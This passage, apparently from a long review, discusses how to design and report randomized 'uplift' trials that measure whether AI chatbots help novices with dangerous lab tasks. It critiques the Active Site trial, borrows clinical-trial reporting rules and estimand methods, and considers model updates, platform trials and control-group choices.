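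They made this last change before unblinding, so they could not have chosen a threshold to favour one arm. But it altered the primary outcome, which required success at all three core tasks. In the AI arm, 14 people met the new standard for success at producing the virus, but only ten reached the milestone meant to mark partial progress. This is possible because the two measured different things, but it suggests that the standard for success had become fairly low. Hong and colleagues disclose the change but do not report how many people would have succeeded under the original target, so readers cannot tell how much it affected the results.

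The change of statistical test is easier to assess. The researchers had registered a two-proportion z-test, which relies on an approximation that is unreliable when there are very few successes, and they replaced it with Fisher's exact test before unblinding. For the primary outcome, the switch was clearly right and did not change the conclusion. For cell culture, the simplest form of the original test, applied to the published counts, gives a P value of about 0.04 instead of 0.059. These values represent almost the same strength of evidence, but only the first falls below the significance threshold. If the researchers had not recorded the new test while they were still blind, a suspicious reader might have thought they switched tests to hide uplift.

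Because participants knew which arm they were in, those without AI might have become discouraged, or tried harder to prove a point. The published data are somewhat reassuring, since dropout was almost equal and questionnaires showed similar effort and frustration in both arms throughout. Contamination also seems to have been limited. In an exit survey, four of the 76 people in the internet-only arm admitted using AI during the study, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. But another seven didn't answer, and anyone who broke the rule had a reason not to admit it.

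The arrangement with the funders is harder to judge from outside. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, and Sentinel Bio each paid for part of the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues disclose this and state that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. They do not say the same about publication, which the board had to authorize after weighing the ethical risks. The trial found no significant uplift, a result that an industry body would presumably welcome.

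There is no sign that the funders interfered, and registration limits how much they could have changed the analysis. But readers do not know what the board asked the researchers to change, or whether a funder's representative could have blocked an unwelcome result. If the board had refused permission to publish, readers could at most have learned from the registration that a trial had taken place. A short statement of who could veto publication, and whether the funders' representatives took part in that decision, would have resolved most of this uncertainty.

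### A result about mid-2025 models and novices

The trial measured how much mid-2025 AI models helped people who were new to laboratory work. Participants who took a nonverbal reasoning test at the end scored about one standard deviation above the general average. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and some tasks were simpler than their real counterparts. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

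One possible reason AI did not help more is that laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by watching and doing. Participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants may also have used the models poorly. For example, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem.

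Hong and colleagues report that heavier users were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, and take this as evidence against a simple link between the amount of AI use and success. This evidence is weak, because the results are also compatible with a large benefit. They estimate that each standard deviation of extra use multiplied the odds of success by 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. Participants also chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked the most questions.

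Rodriguez and colleagues put more weight on bad advice from the models. The original team had also noticed this problem, especially in the DNA task, but the recoded figures suggest it played a larger part. This explanation is also the most likely to become outdated. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most consequential mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, and they expect that future trials could find greater uplift.

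In February 2026, Active Site committed to repeating the study as models improve. No repeat appears to have been published by early December 2026, and the reanalysis involved no new participants. The AI arm's 5.2% is therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do with a current model. The internet-only arm's 6.6% may stay useful for longer, because experts had disagreed widely about how novices would perform without AI. A new trial would still need its own internet-only arm, since its recruits and tasks might differ and the internet will have changed.

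## Which difficulties are new, and which has medicine already met?

The Active Site team easily followed most of the clinical rules, but some fit poorly, especially those that assume a fixed treatment. Paskov and colleagues collected similar problems in their interviews, then judged how specific each one is to language models.

### Nine challenges from 16 interviews

The researchers began with a quick search for published uplift studies, then asked the people they reached to suggest other experts (snowball sampling). Of the 53 experts they approached, 16 agreed to an interview. Two people independently coded each transcript, and the team grouped the recurring themes into nine challenges. Two team members then rated each challenge separately, and a third settled their disagreements.

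| Challenge | What goes wrong | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement | A study can test only some of the routes to a real-world outcome | Familiar problem made worse |
| Recruitment | Real attackers won't volunteer, and specialists are expensive | Familiar problem made worse |
| Documentation | Commercial and security secrecy hides a study's methods | Familiar problem made worse |
| Interpretation | People apply a result about one model at one time to later models | Familiar problem made worse |
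| Control conditions | Everyday tools now contain AI, so "without AI" has no obvious meaning | Known problem, usual remedies fall short |
| AI literacy | People differ in how well they use AI, and their skill is changing | Known problem, usual remedies fall short |
| Interference | Control participants use AI themselves or pick up its advice from others | Known problem, usual remedies fall short |
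| Expectancy effects | Participants know they have AI, and their expectations may affect the result | Known problem, usual remedies fall short |
| Intervention fidelity | The model changes during the study | Native to language models |

Only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company, although the researchers tried several times to reach more. The list may therefore omit problems that company staff face, such as pressure over release dates. Fourteen interviewees worked at American institutions. Paskov and colleagues describe their ratings as structured judgement rather than objective classification.

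The list also has no entry for statistical power, the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Paskov and colleagues sorted the challenges by the kind of validity they threaten and left out the kind that concerns statistical estimation, because the interviewees were worried about other things. But the interviews took place while the Active Site trial was still running, and low power turned out to be that trial's biggest weakness. The omission probably reflects what practitioners were thinking about at the time more than what can go wrong.

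Whether the "usual remedies" fall short also depends on which trials uplift studies are compared with. One interviewee expected far more cheating in uplift studies than in drug trials, where the control group probably can't get hold of the drug. That contrast is fair for an experimental pill but not for a trial of exercise, since anyone in the control group can go for a run.

### Medicine beyond the drug trial

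Medical researchers also run trials of surgery, talking therapies and social programmes. Participants in these trials often know which treatment they are getting, and the treatment varies with the person who delivers it. CONSORT has one extension for non-drug treatments and another for social and psychological interventions.

Surgery is a close parallel to AI literacy because the result of an operation depends partly on the surgeon. Under the non-pharmacological extension, authors report eligibility criteria for the centres and people providing the treatment, according to the item list in *Revised STandards for Reporting Interventions in Clinical Trials of Acupuncture (STRICTA)*. Reviewers can then look for a surgeon's number of cases or years of experience, as *Protocol for a systematic review of reporting standards* plans to do for procedures on leg arteries.

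In an uplift study, participants operate the chatbot themselves, so the equivalent information is their own experience with AI and any training they received. Because the Active Site trial gave everyone a four-hour course, its result applies to novices with at least that much preparation. The parallel with surgery is imperfect because surgeons as a group don't become much more skilled within six months, whereas one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees thought the public's growing familiarity with language models could change the results of a repeat study in that time.

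Surgeons and therapists also never deliver a treatment exactly the same way twice. The non-pharmacological extension therefore has authors describe the treatment's components and how they tailored it to individuals, standardized it, and checked that providers kept to the protocol. *Intervention Integrity in Mindfulness-Based Research* recommends the same items for trials of mindfulness courses. TIDieR (Template for Intervention Description and Replication), a separate checklist for describing treatments, includes items on who provided the treatment and how closely they followed the plan.

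British guidance on "complex interventions" suggests a way to allow some variation in a treatment while keeping clear what is being tested. An intervention can be complex because of the number of components, the skills that providers and recipients need, or the flexibility of delivery. Skivington, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *A new framework for developing and evaluating complex interventions*, advise researchers to standardize what a treatment does more than its exact form. Researchers break the treatment into components and agree in advance which variations to permit or prohibit. In a pilot trial of minimally invasive surgery to remove the oesophagus, for example, the team agreed on the core components of the operation and planned to monitor them with photographs.

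Uplift researchers could do something similar by defining the treatment as access to a leading model that reads images and searches the web, then listing the updates they would accept. However, Skivington and colleagues say that a treatment should ideally stay fixed while researchers measure its effectiveness, and their advice on refining it assumes that researchers decide when to change it. An AI company can change its model for every participant at once, partway through a trial, without telling anyone. Medicine has plenty of experience with treatments that vary, but much less with treatments that an outside company can change in this way, so the "native" rating for this challenge seems right.

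Trials of psychotherapy have always had expectancy effects, so medicine met this difficulty long ago, though it still hasn't solved it. *Reporting randomised trials of social and psychological interventions* (Montgomery, Grant and colleagues, 2018) sets out CONSORT-SPI, the CONSORT extension for such trials. It replaces the heading "blinding" with "awareness of assignment", under which authors report who knew which treatment each participant was getting. This is honest, but readers learn only that expectations could have influenced the result, not by how much.

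CONSORT-SPI also covers matters that ordinary CONSORT treats only briefly. Researchers should report how they expected the treatment to work, if they specified this in advance, and how far participants took it up. They should disclose any part the treatment's developer played in designing, running, analysing or reporting the trial. In an uplift study, the developer would be the AI company. Researchers should also disclose any incentives. Paskov and colleagues point out that rewards for good performance can imitate real-world motivation but may also tempt the control group to cheat.

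According to Skivington and colleagues, an experiment that produces only numbers is rarely adequate for a complex intervention. They recommend adding a process evaluation, which examines what participants received, how it changed what they did, and how the setting affected the outcome. The RAND and SecureBio reanalysis of the Active Site trial was in effect a process evaluation done after the fact. If the original team had planned one, they might have caught the overly generous scoring before publication.

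Uplift researchers should not borrow everything from these documents, though. CONSORT-SPI drops the distinction between primary and secondary outcomes, and Skivington and colleagues say that a sharp distinction is not always appropriate. Treating outcomes equally makes sense for a social programme meant to improve several parts of people's lives, but in a misuse study it would make it easier for a company to emphasise whichever outcome showed the least uplift.

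There is also little evidence that the additional items change what authors report. Gray, Sullivan and colleagues (2012), in *Adherence of trials of operative intervention to the CONSORT statement extension*, scored surgical trials on a 30-point checklist before and after the non-pharmacological extension appeared. The average score rose by 3.95 points between 2004 and 2010, but the improvement came in items from the original CONSORT. *Characterization changes and research waste in randomized controlled trials*, a review of trials for acid reflux and hiatus hernia, found that 28 of 35 non-drug trials explained how they had standardized the treatment, but only three explained how they had checked or encouraged providers' adherence to the protocol.

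### Medicine's rules for AI tools

Medicine has had reporting rules for trials of AI since 2020. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) presented CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the 2010 version of CONSORT. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presented SPIRIT-AI, which adds 15 items to the 2013 version of SPIRIT. More than 100 experts rated the proposed items in a survey. A smaller group of 31 then met for two days and kept the items that received at least 80% of the vote.

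*Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of artificial intelligence interventions* illustrates the new reporting items with a tool that diagnoses arthritis from knee X-rays. Authors must state which version of the tool they used and whether it changed during the trial. They must also describe how they obtained, selected and processed the X-rays, and the image quality required. Otherwise, a tool that works only on perfect images could appear ready for use in an ordinary hospital.

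Other items concern the people who use the tool. Authors must explain who handled the inputs, what expertise this took, what the tool produced, and how its output affected decisions. If a tool estimates the probability that a patient has a disease, readers need to know what probability led doctors to treat. Authors must also report any analysis of the tool's errors, or explain why they did none. Liu and colleagues worried that AI could make mistakes that people would neither foresee nor notice, and that wide deployment would multiply the damage.

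Trials of medical AI seem at first to follow these rules well. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review that found a median concordance of 90% with CONSORT-AI across 65 such trials. Only ten of the trials reported using CONSORT-AI.

The high median mostly reflects general trial reporting, because 37 of the 51 items come from ordinary CONSORT. Only 20% of the trials adequately reported the algorithm's version, and 42% reported whether and how others could access the AI or its code. A paper could therefore match the median score and still leave readers unable to tell exactly what treatment the participants received.

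### Why chatbots need more

Ko and colleagues examined 74 reports of medical trials of generative AI, nearly all of which tested language models. They asked whether authors had ignored the CONSORT-AI reporting items or whether the items fitted these trials badly. Only 12% of the reports fully described how the researchers acquired and selected inputs. The item on handling poor-quality or missing inputs applied to 72 reports, and none of them fully described it.

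The scoring was strict, because a report got credit for an item only if it answered every question that Ko and colleagues had derived from that item. On a more lenient measure, the average report answered 46% of the questions about acquiring and selecting inputs, but still only 5% of those about poor-quality inputs.

The input items suit X-rays, which researchers can inspect before the AI analyses them. In a chatbot trial, the inputs are mostly messages that participants write as they go. Ko and colleagues want researchers either to set basic rules for acceptable prompts or to state that they deliberately let participants write what they liked. Most uplift studies should probably let participants write freely. A novice may fail because they don't know what to ask, so screening out bad questions would remove part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

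The item on versions fits chatbots better but doesn't cover enough. A name like "GPT-4" covers several versions that perform differently. A chatbot's answers also depend on its settings, its system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every conversation), and how people access it. A public website, for example, may add hidden instructions or tools. CONSORT-AI has no item for the system prompt or the settings, and only 20 of the 74 reports included the system prompt.

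Two trials of the same model could test noticeably different treatments if its settings differ. Ko and colleagues cite a simulation in which researchers repeatedly gave GPT-4o four emergency medicine cases while varying its "temperature", which controls how random its answers are. When the cases included physical examination results, the model's leading diagnosis was correct 100% of the time at a temperature of zero and 89.4% of the time at a temperature of one.

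Liu and colleagues discussed AI systems that keep learning from new data, but left them out of CONSORT-AI because health care had no real examples yet. Researchers must still report any change of version during a trial, but they can do so only if they know about it. The newer *CHART Checklist*, for studies of chatbots that give health advice, also requires the date of the model's release or last update. However, it covers evaluations of the advice itself and was not written for randomized trials.

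The clinical rules are also written for AI with a medical purpose. Authors must state the tool's intended use and users, and explain where it fits in a patient's care. A general chatbot has thousands of uses, and a misuse study examines one that the developer is trying to prevent. Uplift researchers would need to describe who might misuse the model, for what, and with what other resources.

Another difference from medicine is that a chatbot's mistakes may protect the public when they mislead a would-be attacker, whereas a diagnostic tool's mistakes may harm patients. Researchers should still study the chatbot's mistakes, as the reanalysis of the Active Site trial did, because they help show whether low uplift is likely to last.

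### A test for transfer

To decide whether a clinical rule applies to an uplift study, researchers can identify what the rule protects against, then ask whether that threat is present in the study and whether the rule's assumptions hold there. It would be a mistake to base that decision only on the fact that medicine uses the rule or that a chatbot isn't a drug.

Allocation concealment transfers easily to AI trials. A recruiter can favour one arm in a chatbot trial just as in a drug trial, and concealment requires only that researchers can hide each assignment until the participant has enrolled, as the Active Site team did.

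Blinding participants would be useful in a chatbot trial because their expectations can affect the results. But blinding them requires a convincing dummy treatment, and few people would mistake a fake chatbot for a real one. Researchers should therefore look for other ways to reduce the effect of expectations, such as blinding the people who judge the work.

Some rules guard against a problem that rarely arises in uplift studies. CONSORT-AI asks authors to report any minimum input quality required before randomization, because a trial that turned away patients with blurred scans could make a tool look better than it is. In most chatbot trials, participants write nothing to the chatbot until after randomization, so there is no input to screen, and authors can say so.

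When a rule has more than one purpose, researchers should apply the test to each. Intention-to-treat analysis, for example, preserves the benefits of randomization, which uplift studies need as much as drug trials do. It also makes it harder for sponsors to exaggerate an effect, but it doesn't restrain an AI company that hopes to find none. Researchers should keep the rule to preserve the benefits of randomization and add a per-protocol analysis.

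The test can't reveal threats that no clinical rule covers. No item in CONSORT-AI mentions system prompts, for instance. Researchers therefore also need to start from the problems of uplift studies and look for clinical rules that address them. Paskov and colleagues rate eight of their nine challenges as having precedents in earlier trials, so this search should usually find something useful. For a model that changes during the study, however, it finds little more than an instruction to report the version.

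## What is the treatment when the AI model keeps changing?

Readers can learn from a version number that the model changed during a trial, but not which effect the trial then measured. Drug researchers face a similar problem when patients stop taking a drug or add a second one. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), also known as E9(R1), gave them a formal way to handle it, which is to state exactly which effect they want to estimate before they design the trial.

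### The estimand framework

An estimand has five attributes: the treatment and its comparison, the population, the outcome, the handling of events that disrupt treatment, and the measure that summarises the difference between the arms. ICH calls these disruptions "intercurrent events". They happen after treatment begins and affect what the outcome means or whether it exists. For example, if a patient in a painkiller trial takes a second painkiller, any pain relief may not be due to the trial drug.

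Researchers must decide how to interpret the outcome of a patient who stops taking the drug but still comes to the clinic. Missing data is a separate problem, which arises when there is no outcome to record, as may happen when a patient moves abroad.

There are five strategies for intercurrent events:

| Strategy | What researchers do | Medical example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment policy | Use the outcome whether or not the event happened | Count a patient's result even if they took extra medication |
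| Hypothetical | Estimate the outcome as if the event had not happened | Estimate the result if no extra medication had been available |
| Composite variable | Make the event part of the outcome | Count a patient who stops because of side effects as a treatment failure |
| While on treatment | Use the outcome up to the event | Measure a terminally ill patient's symptoms until death |
| Principal stratum | Study only people in whom the event would, or would not, happen | Estimate the effect in patients able to tolerate the drug |

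Researchers may choose a different strategy for each kind of event, but they should base the choice on the question they want to answer, not on the data they expect to have. Drug companies are still working out the details. *Topics requiring clarification* (Fletcher, Wright and colleagues, 2025) lists parts of the framework that remained unclear six years after its adoption.

### An estimand for a six-week trial

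Suppose the radio example becomes a six-week trial. Two hundred adults try to build a radio from loose parts, 100 with a chatbot and the internet and 100 with the internet alone. A complete estimand might read:

- Treatment: access to the internet and to version 1 of the chatbot, with the provider's standard settings and safeguards, compared with access to the internet without AI tools.
- Population: adults with no training in electronics who have used a chatbot before.
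- Outcome: whether the participant has a radio that picks up a chosen station at the end of week six, as judged by someone who doesn't know their arm.
- Disrupting events: if the provider updates the chatbot or changes what it refuses, estimate the outcome as if version 1 had stayed the same (hypothetical). If a participant stops using the chatbot, or someone in the control arm starts using one, count their outcome anyway (treatment policy).
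- Summary measure: the difference between the arms in the percentage of people who succeed.

Now suppose the provider updates the chatbot at the end of week three. By then, 15 people in the AI arm and 10 in the control arm have a working radio. By the end of week six, the totals are 54 and 30. The researchers could report at least three effects:

- 24 points, if they count everything that happened (treatment policy). This is the effect of six weeks' access to a service that changed halfway through.
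- 5 points, if they stop the clock at the update (while on treatment). This is the effect of three weeks' access to version 1.
- 15 points, if they estimate what version 1 would have achieved in six weeks (hypothetical). Before the update, the AI arm had 1.5 times as many successes as the control arm, and 1.5 times 30 is 45.

Only the 15-point figure matches the estimand, and it depends on an assumption that nobody can check. If the AI arm would have kept a fixed lead of five people instead of a fixed ratio, the answer would be 5 points. For this situation, ICH recommends a sensitivity analysis, in which researchers keep the estimand and vary the assumptions. Here they would have to report a range, such as "5 to 15 points". The researchers need to write down the estimand beforehand because a company that hoped for a low number would prefer 5, and one that wanted to advertise its update would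 prefer 24.

A new refusal policy is harder to notice, because the model's name may stay the same. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had seen more refusals from nominally the same model, and could no longer get the earlier snapshot. In the radio trial, the chatbot might start refusing questions about mains electricity. If the researchers count all outcomes regardless of the new refusals, they learn how much the service helps people with those refusals in place. If they estimate what would have happened without the new refusals, they learn how much the underlying model could help. A company needs the first estimate to know whether its safeguards work, and the second to decide whether it needs safeguards at all.

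Excluding everyone who received a refusal would undo the randomization, just as excluding frustrated participants does. Only people who have reached the power supply are likely to ask about mains electricity, and nobody can identify which people in the control arm would have reached it with the chatbot.

When a participant stops using the chatbot, researchers can still measure the effect of access by including that person's outcome. The effect of continued use is vague unless they say what would have kept the person using it. Counting the person as a failure makes sense for a drug that patients abandon because of side effects, but it makes no sense for someone who stopped because the chatbot had already taught them enough.

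Participants who lose interest in the chatbot also make the results of the two arms more similar, which helps a sponsor who hopes to find no effect. For trials meant to show that two treatments are equivalent, ICH allows researchers to choose an estimand that is more sensitive to differences. A misuse study should include at least one such estimand.

### Three definitions of the treatment

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by deciding what they mean by "the AI" in the first place. There are three plausible definitions:

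| Treatment | What the result describes | Decision it serves | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One frozen model version | That version, with stated settings and tools | Whether to release that model | The version may be out of date when the results appear |
| Whatever one provider offers during the trial | A changing service over a stated period | Whether the service and its safeguards are acceptable as people actually use them | Nobody can repeat the trial or say which version caused the effect |
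| The best available combination of models and tools | What AI as a whole could do for someone at that time | How much a government should invest in other defences | It says little about any single company's model |

Testing a frozen version of the model gives the cleanest result, but researchers usually need the provider's help to get one. Paskov and colleagues suggest that providers guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study, label every version and configuration, and offer snapshots through secure research environments. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are easier to freeze because researchers can keep their own copy.

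Testing whatever the provider offers is reasonable for an employer considering a subscription, since employees will get the updates too. The employer needs to know that the trial covered, say, March to May 2026, and that the June version could be better or worse.

Defining the treatment as the best available combination of models suits questions about attackers, who have no reason to use only one company's models. The Active Site trial came closest to this definition, with a changing set of models from three companies. Researchers still have to decide what counts as "best", and a rule fixed in advance would help, such as adding any model that beats the current ones on a named benchmark by a stated margin. Otherwise, they could add or leave out a model depending on how the trial was going.

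A result for one definition of the treatment is weak evidence for a decision that depends on a different definition. For example, if a company finds no uplift from a frozen model in its own chat window, that doesn't show the same model will be harmless once other companies have connected it to search tools and laboratory software.

### Simultaneous and uneven updates

If the provider updates the model for everyone in the AI arm on the same day, everyone in that arm still receives the same treatment. In the radio trial, that treatment becomes "three weeks of version 1, then three weeks of version 2". Each participant *i* has an outcome under that sequence, Y*ᵢ*(1→2), and an outcome without AI, Y*ᵢ*(0). Random assignment still allows an unbiased estimate of the average difference between them. As Paskov and colleagues put it, the study then measures the effect of exposure to a changing system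 over a set period, not the effect of one fixed model.

Suppose instead that the provider updates only some accounts. Using version 1 throughout would raise success by 10 points, while starting with version 1 and then getting the update would raise it by 30. The trial's result then depends on what share of accounts got the update. Assuming the updated accounts are typical of the rest, the average effect is 14 points if a fifth were updated and 26 if four-fifths were. The comparison with the control arm is still randomized, but it estimates the effect of whatever mixture the provider's rollout schedule produced. Researchers can't determine that mixture without a record of which version each account had.

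When researchers do know which version each person had, comparing the versions directly could be worse. For example, providers might update their most active users first. If those users succeed 60% of the time and everyone else succeeds 40% of the time, a useless update will appear to add 20 percentage points.

A simultaneous update is harmless in this sense only if all participants are at the same stage of the trial when it reaches them. If they join over several months, an update in May affects some on their first day and others on their last. Researchers can limit the problem by enrolling everyone at once, as the Active Site team did, or by randomizing people within each month's intake so that the two arms have similar start dates.

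Researchers could measure what an update added by randomly assigning half of the AI arm to keep the old version and comparing the two halves. Companies often release products in phases, and one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this an underused opportunity. A phased release that isn't randomized allows the same comparison only if the order of release is unrelated to users' ability or motivation.

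### Today's users and practised users

Even if the model is frozen, its users' skills change. A trial measures how much the model helps people with their present skills, but a safety decision may depend on how much it will help people who have had years to learn to use it well. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that people often conflate the two. Another, who worked at an AI company, expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. METR says that outside developers may also take months to build tools and techniques that make a new model more useful.

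The average effect of a model could rise a lot as more people learn to use it, even if the model itself doesn't change. Suppose a model raises the success rate of skilled users by 30 points and that of everyone else by 5. If 10% of people are skilled, a trial will find an average effect of about 7.5 points. If 60% are skilled two years later, the average will be 20 points. This assumes that people who learn later will benefit as much as today's skilled users, who may simply be more able.

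Researchers can avoid that assumption by making skill part of the treatment. They could randomly assign some participants to an extra arm with the same model and 40 hours of training in how to use it. The difference in results between the two AI arms would show what the training added. This would cost more, and it couldn't cover techniques nobody has discovered yet, so researchers should label any claim about users several years from now as partly a forecast.

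### How long a result stays valid

*Principles and Guidelines* provides a template for stating results. Researchers name the population, the task, the kind of AI access, the comparison, the study period, and the estimated effect with its confidence interval, then state that applying the result beyond this scope requires more evidence. The template includes the study period but doesn't indicate how long the result remains valid.

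A finding of no uplift probably becomes outdated sooner than a finding of large uplift. If a 2025 model helped novices substantially, a more capable model in 2026 probably will too, unless its safeguards are stricter. But the next model might help novices even if the 2025 model didn't. Companies should therefore say in advance what would make them stop relying on a reassuring result, such as a new model that scores well above the tested one on a relevant benchmark.

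Repeated trials can also mislead if readers look only at the difference between the arms. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this the "boiling frog" problem, in which the reference point shifts gradually and hides a large change in what people can do. For example, better ordinary tools might raise the success rate in the control arm from 10% to 50%, while the rate in the AI arm rises from 20% to 60%. The uplift is 10 points in both trials, but far more people can now do something dangerous. Researchers should report the success rate in each arm as well as the difference.

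### Five lessons from the Active Site trial

Results that go out of date quickly are less of a problem if new trials can keep up with new models. METR published an account by someone who helped run the Active Site trial, with five lessons for AI policy.

The main lesson is that a trial can take too long to run before each release. AI companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of a model's training and its planned release, while the Active Site trial took eight weeks, long enough for four frontier models to launch. METR therefore wants a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year at first, instead of one for every release.

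Another lesson is that people were scarcer than money, especially people good at running complicated operations. Four of them worked on the trial for more than a year. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. METR compares this with two biology benchmarks, VCT, which cost an estimated $0.4 million, and LAB-Bench, which cost $2.9 million. The comparison makes the trial look somewhat better than it should, because researchers can rerun a benchmark on the next model for very little. METR replies that this advantage shrinks when models overtake human experts on most benchmarks within months.

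METR also points out that most of the costs are fixed, and that giving participants another model is straightforward once they have been recruited. This is true if the treatment is the best available combination. But if researchers want to know what each model contributes, each model needs its own arm, which requires more participants.

Studies of whether AI helps teams of experts with new weapons designs will be much harder to run than studies of novices, so METR wants researchers to start piloting them now. Because trials may misjudge real-world effects, policymakers should use them alongside other evidence. Companies should also build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because good safeguards take months to develop.

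If a trial runs for two months and takes another four to analyse and publish, the models it tested are at least six months old when the results appear. Even with two trials a year, those models are about a year old by the time the next results replace them. Faster analysis or a short preliminary result would reduce the delay.

### Can companies take a release back?

METR's proposal requires the release decision to be meaningfully reversible. If a company keeps control of its model, it can tighten the safeguards when a later trial finds dangerous uplift. METR thinks a few months at higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. It accepts that the argument fails if nobody can roll back the release, the stakes are too high, or the wait for the next trial is too long.

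Open-weight models don't meet the condition, because a company can't delete other people's copies. Their developers would need to run a trial before releasing the weights. One practical option is to offer the model through the company's own servers first, run the trial there with the safeguards off, and publish the weights only after seeing the results. The safeguards have to be off because users of an open model may remove them.

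Models that stay on a company's servers only partly satisfy the condition. The company can cut off future access to a model, but it can't erase the answers people saved or make them forget what they learned from it. Withdrawing a model also achieves little if a competitor offers an equally capable one.

The risk also grows with the length of the wait. If the chance of serious misuse is 0.1% a month, the total is about 0.6% over six months and 1.2% over a year. If it is 1% a month, the totals are about 6% and 11%. METR's argument is reasonable for the lower risk but much weaker for the higher one, and companies won't know which they face until someone runs the trial. They should at least commit in advance to what they will do if the trial finds a given level of uplift. Otherwise, a release may be reversible in principle, but the company will be under commercial pressure not to reverse it.

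### Platform trials

Medicine has a faster alternative to starting a new trial for every treatment. An adaptive trial lets researchers change parts of the design as results accumulate, according to rules they set beforehand. *Platform trials*, a review of their use in medicine around surgery, explains that a platform trial also lets researchers add and remove treatments under one master protocol, and can run for many years. The treatments usually share a control group.

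The British RECOVERY trial of treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19 shows how quickly a trial can start and produce results. *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* (Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2022) reports that the investigators began drafting the protocol on 9 March 2020 and randomized the first patient ten days later. *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* reports that they had randomized 11,303 people by 8 June, including 6,425 in the comparison of the steroid dexamethasone with usual care. They announced the result of that comparison on 16 June. According to the University of Oxford, dexamethasone had reduced deaths by a third among patients on ventilators and by a fifth among those receiving oxygen without a ventilator. In its first two years, the trial tested 14 treatments in adults and randomized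 more than 45,000 patients. The ISRCTN registry shows that its COVID-19 arms have since closed and that the same platform is now testing treatments for influenza and other forms of pneumonia.

An uplift platform could work in much the same way. Researchers would keep one laboratory, one set of tasks and one internet-only arm, add each important new model as an arm, and close the arms for models that people no longer use. Testing four models separately with 100 people in every arm would take 800 participants. Sharing a control arm of 200 would reduce that to 600 and make the confidence intervals about 13% narrower. RECOVERY also began with four treatments and assigned two patients to usual care for every one assigned to each treatment. But if the shared control arm does unusually badly by chance, all four models will look more dangerous than they are.

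Researchers should compare each new model only with control participants recruited at the same time. *Flexible trial design in practice* (Sydes, Parmar and colleagues, 2012) describes this rule in STAMPEDE, a British-led platform trial for prostate cancer that began in 2005. In an uplift study, last year's control participants used the internet as it was then and may have had different skills, so including them would mix the model's effect with the effect of time. The "continuous" trial METR suggests, with new participants joining as new models come out, would need the same rule.

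Medicine's rules for dropping treatments are less suitable for uplift studies. At STAMPEDE's second interim analysis in 2011, a treatment had to reduce the rate of treatment failure by at least 8% to continue. Celecoxib had reduced it by about 2%, so the researchers decided to drop it and stopped assigning patients to it the same day. This is sensible for a drug, because a tiny benefit may not justify the side effects. But in a misuse study, researchers may need to detect a small increase in success, and dropping a model early because it shows little uplift would leave too little data to call it safe. An uplift platform should stop an arm early when uplift is clearly large, so that the company can act, and keep recruiting when uplift looks small.

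Researchers can check the data repeatedly without producing many false alarms if the threshold for stopping is strict. The RECOVERY trial's monitoring committee decided to consider stopping early for benefit only if the reduction in deaths was at least 3 to 3.5 standard errors. Sandercock and colleagues found that, with this threshold, even 20 interim looks would barely increase the overall false-positive rate.

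A platform can still be slow. Recruitment to STAMPEDE's original arms took from late 2005 to early 2013, according to *Adding new experimental arms to randomised clinical trials*. RECOVERY was fast partly because hospitals were full of eligible patients, with more than 400 joining on some days, and because the outcome was survival after 28 days. Uplift researchers have to find volunteers who can spend weeks in a laboratory. Changing a trial while it runs is also a lot of work. In *Changing platforms without stopping the train*, Hague, Townsend and colleagues (2019) describe how staff on STAMPEDE and a similar trial had to redesign forms, databases and training for new arms while still managing the old ones. That work needs the people METR says are scarce, although a permanent team would not have to start from scratch each time.

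### Changes approved in advance

For smaller updates, US guidance on AI medical devices offers a simpler approach. The FDA's nonbinding *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how a manufacturer can get future changes to a device authorized along with the device. The plan has three parts: a description of the specific changes, a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. The 2025 version of the guidance keeps the same three parts.

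An uplift protocol could include a similar plan, with a list of acceptable updates such as faster responses or bug fixes. After any update, the researchers would give the model a fixed set of test questions and compare its answers and refusals with earlier ones. If the differences stayed within limits set in advance, the trial would continue as before. If not, the researchers would record the date and follow the strategy in their estimand. Asking the same questions every day would also help them catch updates the provider hadn't announced.

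The main obstacle is that uplift researchers, unlike device manufacturers, rarely control the software. They would need the provider to agree to announce changes and keep the old version available until the trial ends. The plan also works only for changes that somebody can describe beforehand. A new generation of models may have abilities that nobody thought to list, in which case researchers should test it in a new arm.

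## What may the control group use, and can anyone be blinded?

Even when researchers have defined the AI treatment precisely, the size of the effect depends on what the control group may use. Suppose 30% of novices can finish a task with a new chatbot. The control rates in this table are also invented:

| Control group may use | Control success | Uplift | Question the trial answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
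| No tools | 5% | +25 points | What does the chatbot add to what people already know? |
| Internet without AI | 10% | +20 points | What does it add to the web as it was before chatbots? |
| Present-day internet | 18% | +12 points | What does it add to everything people can already use, including other AI? |
| An older model | 25% | +5 points | What does it add to a model that is already out? |
| A human expert | 45% | −15 points | Can it replace a skilled helper? |

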